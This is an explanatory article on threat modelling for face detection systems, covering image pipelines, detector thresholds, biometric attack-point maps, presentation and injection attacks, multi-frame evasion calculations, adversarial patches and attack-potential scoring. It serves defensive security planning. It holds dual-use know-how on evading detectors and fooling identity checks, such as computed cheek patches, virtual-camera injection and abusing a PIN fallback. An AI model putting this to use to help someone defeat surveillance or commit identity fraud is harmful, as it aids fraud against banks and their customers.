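# Threat modelling for face detection systems: what an attacker can change outside the classifier

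## How a camera image becomes a detected face

A face detector finds the human faces in an image and outputs the position of each one, usually as a rectangle, without identifying the person. Door locks and banking apps use face detection as the first step of an identity check, and police watchlist cameras use it to pick faces out of a crowd before comparing them with a list. Shops use it to count visitors, and publishers of street photographs use it to find the faces they must blur. The detector contains a classifier, the trained model that scores regions of the image as face or not face.

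Threat modelling means working out, before anything goes wrong, who might want a system to fail, what they can reach, and what they could change there. In face detection, most of what they can reach is outside the classifier, so a threat model starts with the whole chain, from the scene in front of the camera to the lock, list or counter that uses the result.

### From light to a frame

A camera records the light that reaches it, so it captures a face on a poster in the same form as a face on a person. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, describe the steps that follow for self-driving vehicles, and their description fits almost any digital camera. A lens focuses the light on a sensor, a grid of light-sensitive elements. These elements measure only brightness, so manufacturers cover them with a mosaic of colour filters, usually a repeating block of one red, one blue and two green.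 Many sensors read out the grid row by row, so the top and bottom of a frame come from slightly different moments.

The raw readings then go to an image signal processor, the circuit that turns them into a viewable picture. It estimates the two colours that each element did not measure from the neighbouring elements, reduces the number of brightness levels and smooths out noise. It may also scale, crop and compress the picture. Software later in the process uses the finished picture to adjust the exposure and gain of the next one, so a bright lamp in one corner can change how the camera records a face in another.

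A networked security camera compresses its video, discarding detail to save space, and sends it to a recorder or server that decodes it back into pixels. On a phone or laptop, the operating system passes frames to an app or a browser. Either way, the detector's input has already been through several pieces of hardware and software, often from different suppliers.

### From frame to box

Most systems shrink the frame before they search it, because a detector's work grows with the number of pixels. A frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels reduced to 640 by 360 has a ninth as many. (An attacker can also exploit the way software discards pixels when it shrinks a picture.)

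The detector must find faces whose positions and sizes are unknown. Older designs slid a small window across the image, then shrank the image and repeated the scan. A current neural network does the equivalent in one pass. It computes several grids of numerical summaries from the image, with fine grids for small faces and coarse grids for large ones. For each grid cell, it outputs a score and the outline of a box. A common arrangement uses three grids, with one cell for every 8, 16 and 32 pixels along each axis. An input of 640 by 640 pixels then gives 6,400, 1,600 and 400 cells, or 8,400 candidates in total.

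Ordinary code then processes those candidates. In *DNN-based Face Detection And Recognition*, a tutorial for the free vision library OpenCV, Wang and Feng use a small detector named YuNet and discard every candidate that scores below 0.85. One face usually produces candidates in several neighbouring cells, so the program next keeps the box with the highest score and deletes any other whose overlap with it reaches 0.3. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

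That second setting alone can drop a face from the output. Two boxes of equal size, level with each other, have an overlap of 0.3 or more when they are about 54% of a face width apart or less, measured sideways between their centres. If one person stands half hidden behind another, the program can output only one face even when the classifier gave both a high score.

Each surviving entry holds a box, a score and five landmarks for the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Detection ends there, and a separate model does face recognition, which compares a detected face with stored faces to confirm or find an identity. In the OpenCV tutorial, the detector is 338 kilobytes and the recogniser is 36.9 megabytes. The program uses the landmarks to crop the face and bring it into a standard position, and the recogniser turns the crop into a list of numbers, often called a template.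 Two templates count as the same person when their similarity reaches 0.363. This threshold is independent of the detector's threshold of 0.85.

Recognition also depends on the detection result. When the tutorial's program finds no face in a photograph, it prints an error and stops before recognition. When it finds several, it aligns and compares only the first face in the list. If that face is on a poster on the wall, the program does not compare the live person's face with anything.

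Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, keep the two kinds of failure apart in the same way. A recognition failure leaves a known person unrecognised or takes that person for someone else. A detection failure happens earlier and takes one of three forms:

- A missed face is a real face in view that the detector does not report.
- A false face is something the detector reports that is not a live person's face. It may be a pattern in a curtain, but it may equally be a good photograph, which the classifier scores highly because it does look like a face.
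- A badly placed box lies on a real face but sits off-centre, cuts part of the face away or takes in too much background.

A badly placed box can change the result of later stages, such as face recognition. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) altered 3,000 celebrity photographs so that a recogniser would fail to match them. They kept the recogniser the same and varied the detector that cropped the faces. One method of alteration succeeded every time when the attacker had prepared the images with the same detector as the target system, but only 22% of the time with one mismatched pair of detectors. The difference in cropping alone caused this drop in the attack's success at preventing a match.

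The effect of each error depends on what uses the result. A missed face stops a match from starting, lowers a visitor count, and leaves a bystander recognisable in a photograph that the publisher meant to blur. A false face inflates the count but has little effect on blurring. Many identity systems also run a liveness check, which tests whether the face belongs to a live person who is present, before attempting a match. The standard term is presentation attack detection (PAD), and Europol's *Biometric vulnerabilities* (2025) treats liveness methods as one part of it. A liveness check needs a detected face to work on, and it is a separate model with its own threshold.

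### How many pixels a face gets

Whether a detector can find a face depends heavily on how many pixels the face covers, which a buyer can calculate before installing the camera. A camera with a 90-degree horizontal view covers a strip twice as wide as its distance from the scene, so at 5 m it covers 10 m. A frame 1920 pixels wide then has 192 pixels per metre, and a face 16 cm wide spans about 31 pixels. After the system shrinks the frame to 640 pixels wide, the same face spans about 10.

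For other cameras, the width of the face in pixels is

image width in pixels × face width ÷ (2 × distance × tan(half the viewing angle)).

According to Hugging Face's *YuNet* page, that detector can find faces between about 10 by 10 and 300 by 300 pixels, a range that comes from the way its developers trained it. The person at 5 m is therefore right at the lower limit, and at 6 m the face covers 8.5 pixels and falls below it. With the same camera, the width of the image that reaches the detector fixes the band of distances in which it can work:

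| Width of image given to the detector | Face width at 5 m | Face shrinks to 10 pixels at | Face grows to 300 pixels at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 pixels | 31 pixels | 15.4 m | 0.51 m |
| 1280 pixels | 20 pixels | 10.2 m | 0.34 m |
| 640 pixels | 10 pixels | 5.1 m | 0.17 m |
| 320 pixels | 5 pixels | 2.6 m | 0.09 m |

These figures are optimistic because they assume a sharp, well-lit face turned to the camera. They also depend on a limit published with a March 2023 release of YuNet. The OpenCV tutorial now loads a May 2026 release, so anyone relying on the limit should measure it on the version they use.

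Other detectors have similar limits, measured in different units. According to the model card for Google's *Face Detection*, the service may miss faces with fewer than 10 pixels between the pupils. Adult pupils are roughly 6 cm apart, which gives 12 pixels at 5 m in the full frame and 4 in the shrunken one. The card also lists faces that fill more than 90% of the image's height or width, are turned far to the side or tilted by more than 45 degrees, or are dark, blurred or partly covered. A person can cause nearly all of these conditions without touching any software, in some cases by standing further back.

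### Where an attacker can reach the chain

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually limited to small pixel changes, computed to make a particular model make a mistake. It affects the classifier, but the attacker has to introduce it outside the classifier, either by printing it on something the camera will film or by altering the image data on its way there.

*An Analysis of Minutiae Matching Strength* (Ratha, Connell and Bolle, 2001), a paper on fingerprints, contains the best-known list of such entry points. The list has eight places to attack a biometric system, meaning one that recognises people by bodily characteristics. Four are components: the sensor (point 1), the feature extractor that turns the sensor's output into a template (3), the matcher (5) and the database of enrolled templates (6). The other four are the connections from sensor to extractor (2), from extractor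 to matcher (4), from database to matcher (7), and from matcher to whatever acts on the decision (8). The typical attack on the extractor or the matcher is a Trojan horse, malicious software that replaces the genuine module and outputs what the attacker chose.

Busch (2017), in *Biometric Systems and PAD*, traces the attack diagram in ISO/IEC 30107-1, the international standard on presentation attacks, to another article that the same three researchers published in 2001. *Biometrics 101*, by Bolle, Connell and colleagues (2002), extends the map to eleven points by adding the enrolment process, its connection to the database, and the application that the system protects. It also renumbers some of the old points, so "point 6" means the database in the 2001 map and the matcher's output in the 2002 version. Anyone comparing two audit reports should check which numbering each one follows.

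Laid over a face system, the 2001 map looks like this:

| Step in a face system | Part of the classifier? | Point on the 2001 map |
|---|---|---|
| Scene, light, lens, sensor | No | 1 |
| Image processor, compression, transport, decoding | No | 2 |
| Resizing | No | 3 |
| Scoring of image regions | Yes | 3 |
| Score threshold, merging of boxes, crop | No | 3 |
| Liveness check | No, a separate model | None of its own |
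| Conversion of the crop into a template | No, a separate model | 3 |
| Transfer of the template to the matcher | No | 4 |
| Comparison and match threshold | No | 5 |
| Gallery of enrolled faces | No | 6 |
| Transfer from the gallery to the matcher | No | 7 |
| Decision sent to a lock, app or operator | No | 8 |

Point 3 fits loosely because it combines resizing, the detector, two of its settings and half of the recogniser, which are separate targets for an attacker and often the responsibility of different teams. A visitor counter has no matcher or gallery, so points 4 to 7 do not apply and only the count remains at point 8. Research on the middle stages is also thin. Of the 42 security papers that Kühr and colleagues reviewed, 14 dealt mainly with the physical scene, 15 with the sensor and five with the stage that prepares the image for the model. Their sample concerns vehicles, and a count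 for face systems might differ.

Two points on the map account for most of the attacks called face spoofing. A presentation attack takes place at point 1: the attacker shows the camera something false, such as a printed photo, a phone screen, a mask or a disguise, and every component behind the lens works as intended. The attacker may want to pass as someone else or to avoid recognition. Europol observes that evaluators tend to measure only impersonation, although concealment matters just as much in police work. An impostor with a photo needs the detector to report a face that isn't real, while someone avoiding recognition may do best if the detector misses a real one.

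An injection attack takes place at point 2, where the attacker puts false images into the data path without passing them through the real camera. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions that use a virtual camera, software that the operating system treats as a camera but that plays supplied video. In one, the attacker plays prepared pictures or video of the victim. In the other, a real camera films the attacker, and software swaps in the victim's face before the frames reach the virtual camera. Injected video may lack the paper texture or screen glare that reveals many presentation attacks, because it may not have been made by filming paper or a screen.

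The detector's output does not show where an image came from, since a convincing face gets a high score from any source. The program in the OpenCV tutorial accepts either a camera number or a video file path as input and runs the same detection code on both.

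## Describing the deployment and what counts as a successful attack

A threat model has to describe the particular installation, because a detector that misses one face in five may be good enough for a door lock but nearly useless for a watchlist camera. The UK Government's *Performing threat modelling* advises the people who know a service's hardware, software and data to meet and establish what they are working on and what could go wrong, and to repeat the exercise whenever a design change affects security.

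Three deployments serve as examples. An unattended terminal beside an office's side door unlocks it for enrolled staff. A bank verifies a new customer's identity from a selfie taken on the customer's own phone or in a browser. A shop camera checks the faces of people walking in against a watchlist of suspected thieves.

### Drawing the data flow

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends drawing at least a data flow diagram, with boxes for components and arrows for the data that passes between them. Each arrow is labelled with the data type and protocol. Dashed red lines mark the trust boundaries, where data passes from something the attacker may control to something the defender relies on. Defenders usually authenticate data that crosses a trust boundary, or check it and block anything that fails the check.

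Every face system has a trust boundary at the lens, where it cannot authenticate the incoming light. The defender can only examine the captured image, for example with a liveness check. The other trust boundaries differ between the three deployments.

Suppose the door terminal holds the camera, the models and the enrolled faces in one casing on the outside wall. One cable runs to the lock and another to the office network, over which an administrator enrols staff and changes settings. Anyone in the street can reach the casing, so the boundary separates the whole device from the building, and both cables cross it. If a simple electrical signal on the lock cable opens the door, someone who gets behind the casing can enter without presenting a face to the camera.

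In the selfie check, the boundary falls between the customer's device and the bank's servers. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, describes the usual process in *Deepfake Points of Attack in Remote Identity Verification*. The service captures a selfie and an identity document, compares the face with the document or with stored data, and then makes a decision. The customer, who may be an attacker, owns the camera and the operating system and supplies the document with the reference photo.

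One of Microsoft's design rules is "Never Trust Data from the Client", where the client is the program on the user's side. An app may run a small detector on the phone to help the customer centre their face, but an attacker can forge that detector's result, so the server has to run detection again on the picture it receives. *Identity Proofing Requirements*, from the US standards institute NIST, also requires services that check identities to use technical controls to gain confidence that a genuine sensor produced the picture. These can include checks for a virtual camera or for a phone whose owner has removed the maker's restrictions.

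For the shop camera, Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores* describes a real data flow at a New Zealand supermarket group. The software turns each face into a template and immediately compares it with a central watchlist. When a face matches, the software sends a separate platform an alert containing the person's name, the time, the store and the camera image. Otherwise it sends nothing and deletes the image and template within seconds.

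The drawing of the deployment should also include the member of staff who acts on the alert. In August 2026, managers at a Sainsbury's supermarket in London wrongly accused a customer, Matt Arnold, of shoplifting and told him to leave. According to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter*, the supermarket blamed human error, and Facewatch, which supplies the system, denied that its software was at fault. Facewatch advertises 99.98% accuracy, but that figure covers two algorithms and a human check, not what happens after the alert reaches a shop worker's device.

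With the drawing done, the team lists who can touch each part:

| Part | Door terminal | Selfie check | Shop camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face and scene | Anyone at the door | The customer | Any shopper |
| Camera | Anyone at the door, installers | The customer | Staff, contractors |
| Path from camera to detector | Installers, anyone who opens the casing | The customer | Anyone with access to the camera network |
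| Detector and its settings | Administrator, supplier | Bank and supplier; the customer, for any copy in the app | Shop and supplier |
| Reference faces | Administrator | The customer, who supplies the document | Staff who may add people to the watchlist |
| Action on the result | Lock | Bank's software and reviewers | Staff who receive the alert |

### Stating the attacker's goal

Microsoft asks that each written threat describe the attacker, the conditions they need, what they do, and the consequences for the system's assets and users. Research on classifiers often leaves out those consequences. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, warn that a study of labelling errors may miss something important if the attacker has an easier way to achieve the same goal. In one of their examples, an attacker can knock over a stop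 sign without the effort and expertise needed to make a subtle pattern that fools a car's classifier.

An attacker can get around a face system by simple means, such as following an employee through the door or, if barred from a shop, sending a friend. The team should therefore write each attacker's goal as an event in the world, such as "the door opens for someone who isn't enrolled", and treat a detector error as one possible way to cause it. Most goals amount to hiding, producing a false face, passing as someone else or stopping the service.

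An intruder who hides their face from the detector gains almost nothing at the door, because the door stays shut when no face is detected. Hiding helps only if the company also relies on the terminal's record of who came to the door. The attack fully succeeds if the intruder passes as an employee. Making the detector report a false face is a step towards that goal, but it doesn't open the door by itself. Someone who wants to stop the service can cover the lens, and the damage then depends on how staff respond. If they wedge the door open, the attacker can walk in without fooling any model.

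An impostor in the selfie check may use a printed photo or an injected video, and succeeds when the bank opens an account in the victim's name. NIST's rules allow a service to search its stored faces to check whether an applicant has already enrolled under another name. A repeat fraudster hides successfully if that search fails while the detector and the comparison with the document both succeed. An attacker who wants to stop the service would have to start more sessions than the servers or the reviewers can handle, because a customer who blocks their own camera harms nobody else.

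At the shop, a person on the watchlist succeeds fully if the detector misses their face, because staff receive no alert and notice nothing unusual. The attacker may also leave less evidence than after a recognition failure. TechRadar's *Sainsbury's 'dangerous' facial recognition is back, months after ejecting an innocent shopper* reports that the system deletes the biometric measurements of unmatched shoppers within milliseconds but keeps cropped pictures of detected faces for up to seven days for reviewing incidents. An undetected face leaves no crop, though ordinary security video may still show the person.

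The operator's own statistics cannot include listed people whose faces the detector missed, because a scan begins with a detected face. For example, New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* (2025) covers a seven-month trial in 25 supermarkets. The system scanned 225,972,004 faces, counting repeat scans of the same person, and produced 1,742 alerts, or about one per 130,000 scans. Of those alerts, 1,208 were confirmed matches.

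Attacks with the remaining goals at the shop mostly harm bystanders. A printed face on a shirt or bag can cause a false alert if it resembles someone on the list, and an attacker who makes an innocent shopper match a listed person can get that shopper thrown out. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that two trained staff members verified each alert in that country's trial. Enough false alerts could also stop the service. Nobody attacked the system in the Arnold case, but Sainsbury's still switched it off at that store while it investigated, and live alerts resumed later.

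Human observers limit what an attacker can wear. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a group of banned people who succeed if any one of them gets past face cameras and guards. The guards don't know their faces but make sure that everyone's face is visible, so the disguise has to look like a real, mostly uncovered face. Without guards, the group can wear anything. They predict that an attacker at a checkpoint where a guard also looks at each visitor would prefer a good prosthetic disguise to patterned glasses that fool only the software. Nobody watches the door terminal or the customer's phone, so the attacker there can hold up whatever works. In the shop, the attacker can wear only what staff will ignore, which may include a hat, sunglasses or a medical mask.

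### What happens when no face is found

When a detector finds no face, it returns an empty list, and the designer has to decide what the program does next. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined deployed machine-learning systems with full access to them and found that weaknesses often came from the program logic that combined the outputs of several models. If one model fails to stop an invalid input, later models receive data outside the range they can handle. A face system has this flaw if it responds to an empty list by sending the whole frame, or the previous person's box, to the recogniser.

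When the detector finds no face, sound designs refuse access, ask the user to try again or pass the case to a person. This choice determines which detector errors matter. If the door terminal simply refuses, a missed face delays an employee, and the errors that threaten security are false detections that also pass the liveness check and the match.

A system that asks again after a failed attempt gives an attacker more tries. Evtimov and colleagues observed that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every component, and suggest that systems stop accepting inputs after several wrong ones. NIST sets such limits for online log-in. A system with an adequate liveness check may allow ten consecutive failures, then must impose a wait of at least 30 seconds before each further try. After at most 100 failures, it must switch off the biometric log-in and offer another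 factor if the user has one. Someone who fails on purpose could therefore get the biometric log-in switched off after 45 minutes of waiting.

Those limits suit an account with one owner. A door terminal that identifies people by face alone can't link a failed attempt to an account. A limit for the whole door would let one vandal lock out all the staff, but without one an intruder could keep trying indefinitely. If employees present a card first, the terminal can count failures for each card. The designer must also decide whether an attempt counts when the detector found no face. If it doesn't, an intruder can keep adjusting a photo in front of the camera until the detector accepts it.

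A missed face can help an attacker even at the door if the terminal has a fallback. For example, if it prompts for a PIN whenever it finds no face, an intruder who knows an employee's PIN can cover their own face to get that prompt.

The same applies when the selfie check hands a case to a person. Honest customers take many bad pictures, so the app will normally ask for another one first. NIST requires identity services to document how they handle such failures and recommends offering trusted referees, who are trained to make risk-based decisions about applicants who cannot complete the normal process. It also warns that injected video can reach live sessions with a human agent. A fraudster who expects the referee to be easier to fool than the software may deliberately make the detector miss a face.

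The shop camera cannot reject a shopper or prompt for another attempt, because the shopper has not requested anything from it. Its operator could add a body detector and notify staff whenever someone enters without a detected face, but ordinary shoppers also look down, wear hats and walk behind one another. If this kept the system from detecting the faces of 2% of 3,000 daily visitors, staff would receive 60 notices a day, compared with an average of about one watchlist alert per store every three days in the New Zealand trial. Few shops would keep responding to that many notices.

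### Many frames, many chances

A shop camera sees a person in many frames, so hiding from it is harder than a test on single photographs suggests. Someone walking at 1.4 m per second takes two seconds to cross a 2.8 m stretch where their face is large enough to detect, which gives a system that examines ten frames a second 20 chances to detect it.

Suppose a disguise cuts the chance of detection in each frame to 20%, so the detector misses the face 80% of the time. If the frames are independent, meaning that the result in one doesn't change the odds in another, the chance of a miss in all 20 frames of a visit is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. The system therefore finds the face at least once in about 98.8% of visits. To escape detection in 90% of visits, the person needs a per-frame miss rate *m* for which *m*²⁰ = 0.9, or about 99.5%.

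One detection may not be enough for an alert, since the recogniser also needs a usable crop of the face. If the system waits for three detections before it compares a face, the same disguise succeeds in about 21% of visits instead of 1.2%.

The bigger problem is the assumption of independence. A scarf that hides the mouth and nose in one frame still hides them a tenth of a second later, under nearly the same light and from nearly the same angle. In the extreme case, the disguise defeats the detector throughout 80% of visits and fails throughout the other 20%. The average detection rate per frame is still 20%, but the person now escapes in 80% of visits. Real cases lie somewhere between, because a walking person turns their head and comes closer. A rough way to allow for this is to ask how many separate looks the 20 frames are worth:

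| Separate looks | Escapes when the miss rate is 80% | Miss rate needed to escape 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 99.0% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 97.9% |
| 2 | 64.0% | 94.9% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 90.0% |

The number of looks depends on the method of hiding. Evtimov and colleagues found that when physical objects carried computed adversarial patterns, the model's output in video was close to the attacker's aim in some frames and far from it in others. They suggest treating such inconsistency as a possible sign of attack. An ordinary covering hides the features of the face, so it should be less likely to fail from one frame to the next. The operator can avoid guessing the number of looks by having people walk past the camera in the disguise and counting the walks in which the detector never finds a face.

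At the door, extra frames can help the attacker. If the terminal checks 20 frames and opens at the first success, a photo with a 1% chance of passing in each frame would open the door in 18% of attempts, again assuming the frames are independent. Requiring several successes in a row reduces that risk, but it also makes the terminal slower and more likely to reject staff.

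## Deciding which attackers to plan for

A team that knows an attacker's goal still doesn't know how much effort to expect. Someone who wants to get through the office door could hold up a printed photo or spend a month computing a pattern that makes the terminal's classifier fail. The team can't design and test for every method, so it needs a basis for prioritizing some over others.

### What the attacker may change

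Gilmer and colleagues ask of any proposed attack what the attacker is free to change. They distinguish five rules, from the tightest to the loosest:

- **Indistinguishable perturbation:** the attacker receives an image and may change it only in ways that no human could detect.
- **Content-preserving perturbation:** the attacker receives an image and may change it visibly, as long as the content survives. A picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person.
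- **Non-suspicious input:** the attacker may present anything that a human observer would take for a real input.
- **Content-constrained input:** the attacker may present anything that carries a required payload, as a spam email has to carry its advertisement.
- **Unconstrained input:** the attacker may present anything at all.

Physical limits apply in addition to every rule. A person standing at a door can cover their face or hold something up, but can't set individual pixels.

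The door terminal falls under the loosest rule, because nobody is watching. Gilmer and colleagues apply the same rule to a stolen phone, since a thief can show its face unlock whatever works. Other researchers had already beaten face unlock on one phone before that paper was written. The shop camera falls under the non-suspicious rule, like the paper's example of a banned group that faces cameras and guards. The disguise doesn't need to resemble the shoplifter's own face, since staff never see what is under it.

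For the selfie check, what an attacker can submit depends on who sees the picture. If software alone decides, the attacker can submit anything. If a person also reviews the picture, it must look genuine to them. At the door, the limits on the attacker can change during the day if a receptionist sits beside the terminal only during office hours.

None of the three deployments falls under the tightest rule, which allows only indistinguishable changes. Gilmer and colleagues looked in 2018 for a real product, service or system whose attackers would need such changes, and found no convincing example. A less noticeable change can help an attacker deny what they did or keep using the method for longer, but an attacker who can't manage one will settle for a conspicuous change that works. For example, a driver who wants to avoid traffic fines has little use for a subtle pattern that fools only the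 plate-reading software, because a person may review the photograph. A spray that makes the plate unreadable in any photograph defeats both the software and the reviewer.

People who post pictures of themselves come closest to needing an invisible change, because they may want a photo that looks good and that friends recognise but a face-matching service does not. Even they can accept a slightly visible change, so the content-preserving rule fits them better. A team that runs a search over uploaded photos should plan for small pixel changes, but a team with a door terminal has much less reason to.

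### The dispute over computed attacks

Research has nonetheless concentrated on the most restricted attacker, who is given a random image and may alter it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers on defences against this attacker. Those defences may not stop other attacks. Gilmer and colleagues took the leading defence of the time for a classifier of handwritten digits and altered only the background around each digit, without trying to be subtle. The classifier got every altered image wrong. In another test, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle, which needed no knowledge of the model, and typically found an error within six tries.

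*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known statement of the sceptical case. A gradient shows which changes to an input would move the model's score most. The paper argues that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given defences against computed attacks a low priority. Two of its three case studies concern phishing websites, so the evidence comes mostly from outside face systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that there is no concrete evidence that a real intruder has ever used gradients to evade software that detects network intrusions.

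The lack of reported cases is better evidence that attacks on selfie checks are rare than that attacks on watchlist cameras are. If a fraudster passes a bank's selfie check under someone else's name, the bank eventually hears from that person and someone works out how it happened, but nobody investigates a face that a shop's detector missed.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn the sceptical case into a calculation. A robust model is one trained to resist adversarial perturbations. It usually makes more errors on ordinary inputs, and they estimate that it can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing to train. Suppose the ordinary model is right on a share *A* of normal inputs, a share *p* of all inputs are attacks, and every attack beats it. The robust model loses *z* in accuracy but handles attacks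 as well as anything else. If all mistakes cost the same, and training is free, the robust model is worth having only when

*z* < *A* × *p*.

If the standard model is 95% accurate and one in every 100 inputs is an attack, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate, which is 0.95 percentage points lower.

The assumption of equal costs matters a great deal, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. If a mistake on an attack costs *k* times as much as an ordinary one, the same reasoning gives a limit of

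*z* < *kpA* ÷ (1 − *p* + *kp*).

The robust model can lose 8.7 points at *k* = 10, or 48 points at *k* = 100, and still be the better choice. A bank loses far more by opening an account for a fraudster than by asking an honest customer for a second selfie, so its *k* may be well above 1.

But the formula counts only attacks that a robust model would stop. Such a model would do nothing against a good photo or a convincing video of the victim, and nearly all the attacks that criminals have used against identity checks are of this kind. Raff and colleagues therefore prefer measures around the model, such as asking for a second proof of identity or having people check a random sample of decisions.

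They also review a printed sticker, worn on a hat, that researchers designed to defeat face software. They classify it as an attack on face detection, although it targeted a recogniser. The sticker worked much less well on recognisers it wasn't designed for, and it drew attention to the wearer.

### What an attacker loses by guessing wrong

The experiment by Croft and colleagues, in which attacker and target shared a recogniser but not always a detector, measures one part of this loss. Their 3,000 photographs showed 300 people, ten pictures each. They altered them with three published attacks, named LowKey, MIM and TIP-IM, which all make small changes to the pixels. They prepared the images with each of seven detectors in turn and tried the results on systems that used each of the seven. (They also varied the method of resizing, which made little difference.)

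When attacker and target used the same detector, all three attacks succeeded 99% to 100% of the time. LowKey's success rate fell the most, by 78 points to 22%, when the attacker had prepared the images with the CenterFace or MediaPipe detector and the target used the one supplied with OpenCV. The lowest success rate was 31% for MIM and 51% for TIP-IM.

Most mismatches did far less harm to the attack. LowKey still succeeded at least 90% of the time in 23 of the 42 possible pairings of an attacker's detector with a different one at the target. Three of the detectors crop faces so similarly that swapping one for another barely reduced the attack's success. The direction of the mismatch also mattered. Images prepared with OpenCV's detector succeeded 92% of the time against a system using CenterFace, compared with 22% when the detectors were reversed.

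An attacker can also prepare for several detectors at once. When Croft and colleagues did this with LowKey, its success against OpenCV's detector rose from 66% to 90% for images first designed around another detector, MTCNN. They reported an overall improvement of up to 27%. An operator who picks an unusual detector and keeps its name secret may gain some protection, but shouldn't count on it.

These are recognition failures, since the study did not measure whether any detector missed a face. It also gave the attacker the exact recogniser and direct control of the image file, and an attacker facing a live camera would usually have neither. The altered pixels shifted the detected box slightly, which weakened two of the three attacks. The main comparison left this effect out, which suggests that the near-perfect results are somewhat high.

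### Evidence that computed attacks are becoming practical

Attacks on unknown detectors in front of real cameras have improved. In *Got My “Invisibility” Patch*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) computed printed cheek patches using several public face detectors at once, so that the patches would also work on detectors they had not seen. They tested the patches with 17 participants on four phones, a laptop and a commercial surveillance camera, without knowing what software the devices ran. The devices detected faces wearing patches with random patterns, but not faces wearing the computed ones.

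They also recorded video with one detector at three distances:

| Distance from camera | Frames | Frames with the face detected | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm, patches | 575 | 3 | 99.5% |
| 60 cm, patches | 645 | 11 | 98.3% |
| 90 cm, patches | 352 | 19 | 94.6% |
| 30 to 90 cm, no patches | 647 | 647 | 0% |

The miss rate drops as the wearer moves back, and Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because the camera captures the pattern less clearly from further away. They tested only up to 90 cm, while a shop camera usually films people from several metres. At a miss rate of 94.6% per frame, someone who appears in 20 independent frames would escape detection in all of them on only about a third of visits. Real frames aren't independent, so the true figure could be a good deal higher.

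The consequences differed between the devices, as they do between deployments. A payment app reported that it had found no face and stopped, so the wearer gained nothing. The surveillance camera's system also took visitors' temperatures, and its temperature sensor stopped working when the system found no face. A visitor with a fever could have used this to avoid the temperature check. Ma and colleagues concede that people may notice the patches and say they focused on places without staff. They also worked the pattern into a medical mask, which would be less conspicuous.

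An attacker can do something similar with light, without sticking anything to the face. In *ProjAttacker*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) projected computed patterns onto a person's face to make a recogniser mistake them for someone else. Switching target identities is easier with a projector than with masks, and the face stays uncovered, which they expected to help with liveness checks. They tested the method both physically and on image files. It targets matching and liveness, so it works only if the detector still finds the face. It also needs a projector aimed at the attacker's head, which is more plausible at an unwatched side door than in a shop.

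*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared their answers with the assumptions behind the six kinds of attack that researchers study most. For each kind of attack, some respondents' systems met the conditions, so none is purely academic. However, the research tended to assume attackers had more access than is realistic, including far more queries to the model than most companies would allow. Grosse and colleagues still recommend defences because some attacks need few queries.

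A computed attack belongs in the threat model when no cheaper method reaches the same goal and something makes it practicable. Any of these can do so:

- The attacker can get hold of the model. An attacker can buy a door terminal and take it apart, and many products may contain a free detector such as YuNet, which anyone can download. Raff and colleagues find robust models most useful after a theft of data, or when customers receive software that an attacker can take apart.
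- The attacker controls the image file, through an upload or a false video feed, so no printer or lens spoils the pattern.
- Someone already sells or publishes a pattern that works on many detectors.
- The prize would pay for experts. Raff and colleagues name governments, banks, and suppliers whose models end up in other companies' products.

On this test, computed attacks rank below simpler ones in all three example deployments. It is easier to impersonate someone with a photo or an injected video, and to hide in a shop with a hat and medical mask. But Raff and colleagues warn that if a company improves only its ordinary security, computed attacks will eventually become the easiest way in. An operator who has just fitted an excellent liveness check should therefore reassess them.

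### Rating the effort

Security laboratories express the effort behind an attack as its attack potential, a score for the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment that the attack needs. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, publishes a points table in its evaluation manual:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | 0 up to a day, 1 up to a week, 2 up to two weeks, 4 up to a month, rising to 19 beyond six months |
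| Skill | 0 layman, 3 proficient, 6 expert, 8 several kinds of expert |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 public, 3 restricted, 7 sensitive, 11 critical |
| Access to the product | 0 unlimited, 1 easy, 4 moderate, 10 difficult |
| Equipment | 0 standard, 4 specialised, 7 custom-built, 9 several custom-built items |

A total of 0 to 9 is "basic", 10 to 13 "enhanced-basic", 14 to 19 "moderate", 20 to 24 "high", and anything above 24 "beyond high". A product that claims to resist attackers of a given level has to withstand every attack that scores within that level.

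Devising an attack can be much harder than repeating it, so evaluation schemes for smart cards and biometric products score the two stages separately. Identification covers working out the method, and exploitation covers repeating the attack by following someone else's instructions. Those schemes have their own points for each stage, but for simplicity the next table applies the general points to both stages of three attacks. It gives the identification score first, then the exploitation score. The scores are rough judgements, and a laboratory's might differ by a few points.

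| Factor | Printed photo at the door terminal | Injected video in the selfie check | Computed patches at the shop camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 4 / 0 |
| Skill | 0 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 6 / 0 |
| Knowledge | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Access | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 1 |
| Equipment | 0 / 0 | 4 / 4 | 0 / 0 |
| **Total** | **1 / 1** | **14 / 4** | **14 / 1** |

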